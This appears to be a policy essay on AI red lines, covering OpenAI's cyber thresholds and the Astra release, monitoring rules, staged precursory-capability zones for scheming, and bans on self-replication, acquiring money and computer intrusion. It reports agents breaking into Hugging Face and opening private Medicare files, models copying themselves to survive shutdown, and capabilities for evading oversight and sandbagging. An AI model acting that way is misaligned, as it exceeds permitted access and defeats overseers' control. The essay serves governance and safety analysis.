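OpenAI kept its wording on halting development until a model reached the relevant threshold. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability. A High model removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. At that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

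OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it had passed all three of OpenAI's indicator tests, which cover finding and exploiting flaws, attacking a simulated network and working consistently. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because none of the tests included the active defences of a well-protected target.

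A small difference in test results can change a model's rating. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for a High rating. That model scored 87 per cent on the consistency benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more certain about the new model than OpenAI had been in the system card, calling it the company's "first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

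Six months later, OpenAI faced the more demanding Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. It continued development where it considered the controls adequate.

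OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, though it had promised to halt development until suitable safeguards existed. OpenAI says the safeguards were ready. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened them, and it judged that they now "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. On OpenAI's account, it had therefore done the required work before the official rating.

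The wording allows this, but it left OpenAI to decide what counted as suitable. The 2025 framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical. So it was deciding how much protection to require when it already had a valuable model to release.

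In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one commentator had warned about this gap in April 2025, praising the document's clearer structure but objecting that its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". The phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one in a million chance of severe harm or one in a hundred.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions on hacking, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and restrictions on risky accounts, so this is not the chance of a successful attack. But an outsider can't tell from the refusal rate alone whether the remaining risk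 is acceptable.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the extra safeguards might also mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to adjust the safeguards to reduce these false alarms.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. This is stricter than dropping the requirement altogether, but if two companies each had such a rule, both could gradually lower their safeguards in response to a third that had none.

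### When a model has already crossed the line

OpenAI's summer slowdown was a response both to Astra's capabilities and to an incident in July, when agents running another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. So an evaluation for a capability line led to a real violation of a behaviour line.

OpenAI responded faster to the break-in than it could have to an ambiguous test result. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

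This was a real setback, and OpenAI accepted it without waiting for other companies to do the same. The pause suggests that companies will stop briefly when they can see what went wrong and know what to fix. It doesn't refute Anthropic's argument about competitors, because a company can survive a pause of a few weeks much more easily than one lasting years.

OpenAI believes that the protections on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. But its internal monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every test and training run in which models used tools. A company that applies its behaviour lines only to released products can miss violations that happen while it is testing whether a product is safe to release.

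OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging worrying activity. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they do not, they are expected to pause the work. The response is therefore fixed in advance, as it would be for a red line. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

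The company also used the incident to build tests in which a model could attack the surrounding system instead of solving a very hard task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but even 100 tests without an attempted attack would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3 per cent.

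Another incident shows how long a violation can go unnoticed. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government therefore could not respond until 12 weeks after the violation.

A rule against opening private files is much clearer than a threshold for helping with biological weapons, and deciding whether an agent broke it doesn't require an eight-week experiment. But the agent crossed that line by opening the files, so there was no advance warning. Faster monitoring might limit the damage from a similar violation, but it could not undo the access.

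## How early and late lines can be combined

A ban on opening private files is clear, but the harm is done once an agent has opened them. A limit on training compute gives much more warning, but it also covers many harmless models. Some policies try to get both advantages by combining an early line with a late one. Others keep the principle of a ban fixed but let officials revise the test for whether it has been broken.

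### Lines in stages

With staged lines, a developer's duties grow as its model gets closer to being dangerous. A company might have to report a model that can find simple software flaws, test it more thoroughly once it can exploit them, and halt development if it can break into well-defended networks. A false alarm at the earliest line only leads to an unnecessary report, so a regulator can draw that line long before the harm.

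Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest how to choose the early lines. They wrote the paper at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They divide a dangerous capability into "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills it requires. In their analogy, a thief who wants to rob a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires good hand-eye coordination and knowledge of how locks work. Before any of that, the thief must be able to find the vault by sight or touch and hold the tools.

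Karnofsky's prerequisite tests follow the same logic, but he uses them mainly to avoid running expensive evaluations too often. Pistillo and Stix attach a duty to each prerequisite. They also sort the prerequisites into zones by how close each is to the red line. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. Roughly from the furthest zone to the nearest, the model can:

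- reason about itself and achieve goals
- reason about who oversees it, and about having different goals from theirs
- work out that it would need to evade or weaken that oversight
- pursue its goals covertly, for example by deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities
- do the same under strong oversight
- manipulate evaluations without anyone noticing.

In every zone, the developer must tell a government AI safety institute about the capability as soon as internal tests reveal it, before releasing the model. The institute protects the information more strictly in the nearer zones and may classify it. It also warns foreign institutes that can keep the information secure. None of the zones requires the developer to stop.

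*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes stronger duties, under which companies would decide which precursory capabilities pose an unacceptable risk without safeguards and commit in advance to the safeguards each of them requires. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) argues that a shared list of these capabilities would also help companies agree on what counts as a warning.

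If a skill is necessary for the danger and the test for it is accurate, a line drawn at that skill will catch every dangerous model. It will also cause many false alarms, because a model may have the skill and never become dangerous. The claim that a skill is necessary can also be wrong, because a model might be able to cause the same harm without it.

The zones may also give less warning than they seem to. In January 2025, a month after the zoning paper, Pistillo wrote that OpenAI's recent models had already shown that scheming was a danger, and that the company's framework didn't cover it. If one new model can cross several zones at once, regulators have little time to respond to each.

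METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template that uses staged lines for companies behind the leading developers. A company needs to run only cheap tests as long as its models score below the leading models of early 2024, score well below human experts on dangerous subjects, and are not specially trained on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the company must start more intensive evaluations and adopt whatever safeguards the results show are needed. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79 per cent and GPT-4o scores 57.4 per cent. METR leaves the threshold score blank, so each company must decide how early to draw the line.

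Adding lines makes each one less conspicuous. A list of six zones needs much more explanation than Schelling's "no gas", which needed none. People may also get used to crossings. If a model crosses four early lines and nothing terrible happens, the fifth may look like another formality, even if development is supposed to halt there.

Advocates of staged lines can reply that only the final line, the one that triggers a halt, has to be widely known. The staff of a safety institute can work with dozens of zones as long as ministers, company boards and the public recognise that line. It should differ in kind from the others, which is hard to arrange for scheming, because deceiving people under *strong* oversight differs only in degree from deceiving them under oversight.

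### When the early duty is cheap

Companies and governments accept early duties more easily when the duties require little of them, but such duties may change nothing. Inspectors reported Iran's first breaches of the nuclear deal quickly, yet governments took years to find a response.

More recently, OpenAI's High level for hacking gave about six months' warning of Astra. The company had to protect its High models, but it did not have to use that time to work out what protection a Critical model would need. It was still working this out in August.

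Even a rule that only requires companies to report can save time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but took about 12 weeks to publish its system card, which describes the tests it ran. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model meets the law's condition for high-impact capabilities. Pistillo and Stix think even this may be too late for governments to reduce the risk effectively.

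An early duty is more useful if it makes somebody prepare for the next line. OpenAI tries to do this in its rules on AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says that by then it must have made significant progress on the safety research, operations and security it would need at the Critical level. "Significant progress" is vague. A stronger rule would require the company to publish its safeguards for the Critical level before it trains a model beyond High.

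### Two signs of the same danger

A policy can also name two signs of one danger and require a response when either appears. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has this form. Its leading indicator, meant to give advance notice, is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. Its lagging indicator, which confirms that progress has already sped up, is a sustained period of several months in which models advance by a generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Either one triggers the halt OpenAI promised for Critical models.

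Suppose each indicator misses a real danger 30 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. A rule that is triggered by either indicator misses 9 per cent of dangers and gives false alarms 19 per cent of the time. A rule that requires both misses 51 per cent and gives false alarms 1 per cent of the time. Responding to either is therefore better when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm.

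The advantage shrinks if both indicators tend to fail together, for example because both rely on the company's own judgement. It also depends on the leading indicator coming early enough. The critique *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* argues that both of OpenAI's indicators come too late and that OpenAI doesn't say how to measure either. If "several months" means six, developers would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator triggered a halt.

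### A fixed ban with a test that can change

A limit on capability may need lowering within months if AI improves faster than expected. If a treaty contained the limit, governments would have to renegotiate the treaty to change it. They could instead put only the principle in the treaty and let experts revise the limit.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how to derive a capability threshold from a limit on risk. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable, stated as the likelihood and severity of a harm. It then builds a risk model, which traces how a capability could lead to that harm. Finally, it works out the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit and sets the capability threshold there.

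Suppose a government will tolerate an added risk *R* of a catastrophic biological attack each year. *N* groups attempt one each year, a share *u* of them use the AI model, and a laboratory success leads to a catastrophe with probability *c*. If the risks are small, the largest tolerable increase in the laboratory success rate is about

*R* / (*N* × *u* × *c*).

If *R* is 0.1 per cent, *N* is 10, *u* is one half and *c* is 1 per cent, the success rate may rise by at most 2 percentage points. If only one group tries each year, the limit is 20 points.

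The uncertainty about *N* alone therefore changes the threshold tenfold. The lower threshold would also be very hard to test. A trial would need about 4,400 people, nearly 30 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 7 per cent.

Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to settle such questions on their own. They recommend that companies use a tolerated level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. Companies would use training compute only as an initial filter to identify models that need closer attention.

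British nuclear regulators also use a form of staged line. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant each year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. However, engineers can estimate the risks of a nuclear plant much better than anyone can estimate those of an AI model.

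The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a principle without stating a tolerable risk. Under its general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but not for use against soldiers. The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which set out what governments must declare and what inspectors check. The strictest list includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use. The least strict includes phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics.

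In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The schedules didn't include Novichok agents, but the general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use one as a weapon. In November 2019 states agreed to add these agents to the strictest list, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The delay left a gap in declarations and inspections, but the ban applied throughout.

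AI negotiators could copy this arrangement by banning AI help with weapons of mass destruction in general terms and putting the current tests in an annex. A model that passed every test could still violate the ban. The arrangement would work better for a use line than for a capability line, because the general-purpose criterion depends on what the owner intends. The same model can serve a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, and its capabilities don't show which use the developer intended.

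The Montreal Protocol lets governments change its limits and deadlines quickly. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, called CFCs, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they decided to eliminate these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for richer countries. They could do this through "adjustments", which need the support of two-thirds of the parties voting, including majorities of both developing and richer countries. An adjustment binds every party after six months, even one that voted against it. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

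### Who gets to change the test

If officials can tighten a test, they can usually loosen it too. The CFC limits became stricter partly because chemical companies developed substitutes, which made compliance cheaper. AI limits are likely to face pressure to loosen, because a model becomes more valuable as it approaches a dangerous capability. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it expected the promise to become too burdensome.

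Koessler and colleagues argue that setting the tolerable risk in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They admit that it also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate, which is why someone outside the company should make or check the estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Outside checks are often missing. According to *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, outside evaluators contributed to the biology and hacking assessments in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, but none assessed self-improvement.

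Independent standards bodies could also write the tests, but they are slow. Pistillo reports that the International Organization for Standardization usually takes about three years to develop a standard. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. He suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reach a preliminary agreement first. That would be faster, but it would let AI companies write the first draft of their own limits.

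Another safeguard is to make tightening easier than loosening. A regulator could tighten a test immediately but have to publish its evidence and wait six months before relaxing one. The wait would give outsiders time to object and make it harder to relax a test just before a valuable release. Banning loosening altogether would go too far, because a mistake such as a ban on GPT-3-level models could then never have been reversed.

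### Stopping unless the developer shows safety

Under most current policies, a developer may keep training a model until somebody finds evidence of danger. Reversing this default would require the developer to stop at an early line unless it can show that continuing is safe. Drug regulators use this approach. A company usually tests a drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and can't sell it until the regulator accepts the evidence.

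Pistillo proposes that AI companies commit not to train a more powerful system or release the current one until a safety case shows that the system is safe. METR's more detailed template would require a company, before increasing the scale of training, to explain how much further it could go without reaching a dangerous capability for which it lacked safeguards. An outside organisation would have to approve the argument, and the company would have to stop at the approved limit.

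The company would repeat its evaluations at least every six months and whenever effective compute grew fourfold. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a fourfold increase takes about six months, so both conditions would require a new evaluation at about the same time. The company would also have to halt frontier development if it couldn't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matched the model's capabilities.

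This makes ambiguous evidence count against the developer, which gives it a reason to pay for better tests. But the developer may be unable to get good enough evidence however much it spends. Pistillo cites an argument that leading companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of producing safety cases that give high assurance, and would be unlikely to pause if they failed to. If that is right, either a strict rule would stop most of the industry or companies would ignore it. He suggests that companies could wait until developers have published the first safety cases before writing them into their policies, and then phase in the duty to act on them. That is more realistic, but it postpones the duty that would make a company stop.

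Companies have already begun to apply safeguards without waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this when it activated ASL-3, and OpenAI did it when it gave its first High rating for hacking, but neither decision stopped development. OpenAI went further with Astra, pausing some internal work before it had confirmed that the model was Critical.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a similar approach for the whole industry, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. To pass the first threshold, they would have to show that they could monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI also proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety measures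 and human abilities improve.

OpenAI suggests tracking progress towards those limits with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but like training compute it is a proxy. A model may predict text well without being able to run a cyberattack, and OpenAI accepts that measures of intelligence don't guarantee that people can control a system.

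It is also unclear who would decide whether a developer's evidence was good enough. In September OpenAI wrote that "we should not pursue" fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), the international standards OpenAI proposed that month were not meant to create licensing, mandatory checks before release or model approval. National governments would choose whether to put the standards into law. In a country that chose not to, a developer could still judge its own evidence sufficient and continue.

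## The criteria applied to a ban on autonomous replication

A developer's evidence should be easier to judge if the ban concerns a simple, recognisable act. Autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human approval, looks like a good candidate. The Beijing scientists and the World Economic Forum authors put it first on their lists. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that it may be easier to define than power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. But the best-known versions of the ban cover different things.

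### Three wordings and three cases

The Beijing statement from IDAIS says that no system should be "able" to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The World Economic Forum's version says AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would prohibit developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

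Three cases show how these wordings differ. In the first, the owner tells an agent to copy its weights to another disk on the same machine. In the second, a coding agent starts another instance of itself to share the work, without asking. In the third, an agent rents a server without being told to and runs a copy of itself there.

| Case | Beijing statement | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
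|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weights when told to | Probably crossed. The owner approved, but the agent showed that it needs no assistance | Not crossed, because the agent followed an order | Probably crossed, because the agent could do the same without an order |
| Starts a second instance | Crossed, unless a general permission counts as approval | Crossed if read literally | Crossed, unless a general permission counts as authorization |
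| Rents a server and runs a copy | Crossed as soon as the agent was able to do this | Crossed when the copy starts | Crossed as soon as a developer built an agent able to do this |

The Beijing and Global Call versions are capability lines, and a condition about approval is hard to fit into a capability line. A computer carries out the same command whether or not anyone approved it, so an agent that can copy itself when told to can usually also do it without being told. A developer could prevent this by keeping the weights where the agent can't reach them. That is possible for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but not for one that publishes the weights.

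The World Economic Forum version avoids this problem because it concerns what the system does. Read literally, though, it forbids the common practice of agents starting helper agents to divide up a long task. If the model runs on its developer's servers, a helper agent is just another stream of requests to them, and it stops when the developer shuts those servers down.

The two-boundary method could produce a narrower ban, under which an AI system must not start a running copy of itself on a machine that its operator hasn't approved. This allows the backup and the helper agent but forbids the secretly rented server. It is still unclear whether the ban is broken if an operator tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and the agent rents another server and installs itself there. The rule could require the operator to name the permitted machines and the maximum number of copies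 in advance, so that a vague instruction would never count as approval.

The Beijing and Global Call versions also cover self-improvement, which is a matter of degree and so harder to define than copying. Negotiators who want a clear ban on replication would do better to cover self-improvement in a separate ban.

### What the experiments found

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI had already crossed this line. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with about 70 billion parameters. They chose models with public weights because a copy of a system such as OpenAI's o1 would still depend on OpenAI's servers.

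The researchers connected each model to a program that let it plan and type commands, then told it to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, with no further help. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. In ten trials each, the Qwen system succeeded nine times and the Llama system five times. Neither refused in any trial. In one of the failures, a system shut down its own model while trying to fix a problem.

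*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, tested 32 models and found that eleven could replicate. Some of the eleven have only about 14 billion parameters and can run on a personal computer.

These results are weak evidence of danger. The researchers told the systems to copy themselves and gave them suitable machines, and nobody tried to stop them. A person could have done the same job with a short script. Anyone could already download the models, so another copy in a laboratory didn't reduce people's control over them.

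Pan and colleagues might reply that the task involved much more than moving a file, since a system sometimes needed over 30 steps of planning and action. They also got systems to make copies that made further copies. In another test, they added code instructing a system to replicate when someone tried to shut it down, and a copy survived the shutdown. This shows that replication could help a system avoid being switched off, but the system was following the researchers' instruction.

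RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides the capability for autonomous replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining the model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and staying there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. All the tasks are simplified versions of what a system would have to do in the real world.

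According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The leading models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and staying on a machine. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

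Testing each part separately shows which skills a model lacks, but it can overstate how well the model would do at the whole task. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four 13 per cent of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested more of the process at once. In these experiments at Palisade Research, an agent had to break into a second computer, transfer a model and its software to it, and get the copy running. The results below exclude runs in which the model refused.

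| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | – | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | – | 16 of 48 (33%) |

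Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the second computer in all 36 runs but got a copy working in only two. A test of hacking alone would have made it look much closer to replicating than it was.

GPT-5.1 failed all 85 attempts, which puts its success rate below about 3.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded a third of the time. A regulator reassured by the earlier result would have had little time to change course.

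The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights and installed a copy of Qwen3.5 instead, so the highest score doesn't, strictly speaking, represent self-replication. The Beijing statement also covers creating a new system "of similar or greater abilities", but Qwen3.5 was less capable than Claude Opus 4.6 in this test. An agent that spreads a weaker model could therefore comply with all three wordings. This is a gap in the ban, because the weaker copies could still break into other computers.

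The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6 model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next computer, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The conditions were still easy. Air and colleagues built each target with one simple weakness and no active defences. They told the agents which computers to attack, and every target had the powerful chips needed to run the model. They think the main obstacle to replication in the real world is probably finding such computers on the internet and getting into them.

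Evidence that a model can replicate also doesn't show that it tends to. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. But Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on another task discovered that people meant to shut it down, then copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a computing cluster under operational pressure. These findings are compatible because the researchers who saw attempts had set up situations likely to provoke them.

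In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models might soon be able to copy themselves across internet-connected televisions, ovens and cameras, according to Business Today's *Anthropic warns of AI may soon hijack smart devices to replicate themselves*. Such a network would have no central point where someone could shut it down. Bonifacic's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) responds that the threat is less novel than it seems, because computer worms have copied themselves without permission for decades. One infected thousands of computers in 1988. But a worm usually repeats the methods its author gave it, whereas the agents in the Palisade experiments found a different way into each machine.

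### Crossed in 2024, or not yet crossed

Whether AI has crossed this red line depends mostly on which stage of replication counts as crossing it. The earliest possible stage is when a system can make a running copy of itself on a machine that someone has given it. The latest is when its copies survive and spread in the real world despite efforts to remove them.

Two models released in July and September 2024 already met the early reading, and neither is known to have caused serious harm by copying itself. A permanent ban at that point would have covered many models that people can run at home, and probably most of their successors. It would also have come too late to recall the two models, because their weights were public before anyone tested them for replication.

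The late reading describes the danger much better, but it gives almost no warning. A simple model of how copies spread shows why it is also hard to test. Suppose each copy makes *n* attempts to create another before someone removes it. A share *h* of these attempts reach a suitable computer, and a share *s* of those succeed. The number of copies will tend to grow if

*n* × *h* × *s* > 1.

Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy that survived for ten days would make 240 attempts. The smaller Qwen3.6 model succeeded in a third of its attempts on suitable computers. At that rate, the number of copies would grow if more than about one attempt in 80 reached a suitable computer. If defenders removed each copy after a day, more than about one attempt in eight would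 have to reach one.

Real computers are better defended than the ones in the study, and a busy intruder might attract attention sooner, so these figures are not a forecast. But they do show that, under the late reading, whether a model crosses the line depends on outside conditions as well as the model. An unchanged model could cross it because more people bought computers able to run it, so its developer could not guarantee before release that this would never happen.

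The only conclusive test would be to release the system and see whether people could stop it. If they couldn't, they would find out too late for the red line to help. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* cites expert forecasts from 2024 that AI could become able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027.

A line between these two readings could still be useful. Researchers could run a limit eval for replication by putting a system in a sealed network and requiring it to find computers, gain access to them, install itself and keep its copies running while a team of defenders tried to remove the copies. The Palisade experiments fall short of this because they had no defenders and did not require the system to find computers.

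The sealed test might not give much warning either. Claude's success rate in the easier Palisade test rose from 6 to 81 per cent between models released nine months apart. A regulator that treated the first success as a warning would have had too little time for a response that took a year. In practice the study gave no warning, because it appeared in May 2026, three months after Anthropic released the model that scored 81 per cent. Developers would need to run the sealed test during training, and governments would need to have a response ready.

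Anthropic and OpenAI have made autonomous replication less important in their frameworks. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy originally made it a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024 the company reduced it to a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer determines whether the company can release it.

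The companies had a reasonable case for these changes, since the early reading turned out to be weak evidence of danger. But models were getting much better at the relevant skills at the time. Moving the threshold to a later, harder test would have dealt with the false alarms and kept a point at which the companies had to act.

### Acquiring money without authorization

An AI system needs a computer to keep running outside its operator's control. It can pay for one, break into one or get a person to provide one. Bans on acquiring money and on breaking into computers would block two of the main routes to replication.

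Experts at The Future Society's meeting discussed barring advanced models from large financial and cloud computing services, so that the models couldn't gather resources for their own goals. Such a ban is clear but very broad, and it might stop an agent from paying a company's bills or adding a server when a website gets busy. The UK AI Security Institute finds that people increasingly trust agents with tasks such as transferring assets, so the ban would forbid something that many customers want.

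A narrower version would prohibit an AI system from obtaining or controlling money without its user's authorization. It would allow an agent to sell its user's old bicycle and pay the money into the user's account, but not to take paid work online and spend the earnings on a server for itself. Broad instructions create difficult cases. An agent told to make as much money as possible, for example, might open an account with a new broker and keep reinvesting the profits.

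One solution is to require that every account an agent uses belongs to an identified person or company that can freeze it. Banks could enforce much of this, because they already check who their customers are. This would provide evidence from outside the AI company, which bans on AI behaviour usually lack. But identity checks may not be enough, because passing them is one of the tasks in RepliBench. A model could also persuade a person to open the account, and that person would look like any other customer to the bank.

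A single violation, such as an agent earning $50, would seldom be serious. The ban is useful mainly as a warning. Models have been better at obtaining money than at keeping themselves running on new machines, so an unauthorized account might appear before a system could survive on its own. Digi24's *Scenariul care se apropie încet de realitate*, relaying a report by Axios, describes how a kind of natural selection among systems that can copy themselves might later favour those best at obtaining computing power, money and influence.

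### Breaking into computers

The wordings on computer intrusion also differ mainly in timing. The World Economic Forum version prohibits any unauthorized access, however little damage it does. The Beijing line applies only to systems able to cause serious harm this way. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives as an example a ban on the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. These include agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so whether an agent crosses the line would again depend partly on how fast the defenders are.

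The World Economic Forum's version of the ban is the clearest, because it depends on the owner's permission. But developers can't yet guarantee that agents will stay within what they are permitted to do. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and SecurityBrief UK reports that some agents in British tests exceeded their permitted scope even when they had a valid way to finish the task. Giving agents easier tasks would therefore not solve the problem.

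Universality is the weakest point. Many countries already punish people for unauthorized access, so a ban on AI intrusions by companies would have precedent. But governments also break into one another's computers, and they would probably demand an exemption for spying and war. Air and colleagues expect some state-aligned groups to want self-spreading AI for the same purposes, so a ban on replication might face similar demands.

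### How the three bans compare

The table scores the narrow, behaviour-based version of each ban: no running copies on unapproved machines, no unauthorized money, and no access without the owner's permission. "High" always means the ban does well on the criterion.

| Criterion | Copying itself | Acquiring money | Breaking into computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High. The operator can list approved machines | Medium. A broad instruction to earn money leaves doubt about what the user authorized | High. The owner can give permission in writing |
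| Verifiability | Low. Moving and running large models is routine in the AI industry, so a forbidden copy may look normal | Medium. Banks keep records, but a person can act for the agent | Medium. Logs and victims can reveal an intrusion, sometimes weeks later |
| Severity | Medium. One copy may do no harm, but many could be impossible to remove | Low. Most violations would involve small sums | Medium. The damage ranges from one opened file to a power cut |
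| Universality | Medium. Few governments want systems they can't stop, but some may want AI that spreads through enemy networks | Medium. Fraud laws are widespread, but rules for agents' accounts would need agreement | Low. Governments would want to keep hacking one another |
| Completeness | Medium. An agent could spread a different model instead | Low. An agent could steal computing power or persuade someone to provide it | Medium. An agent could rent computers legally |
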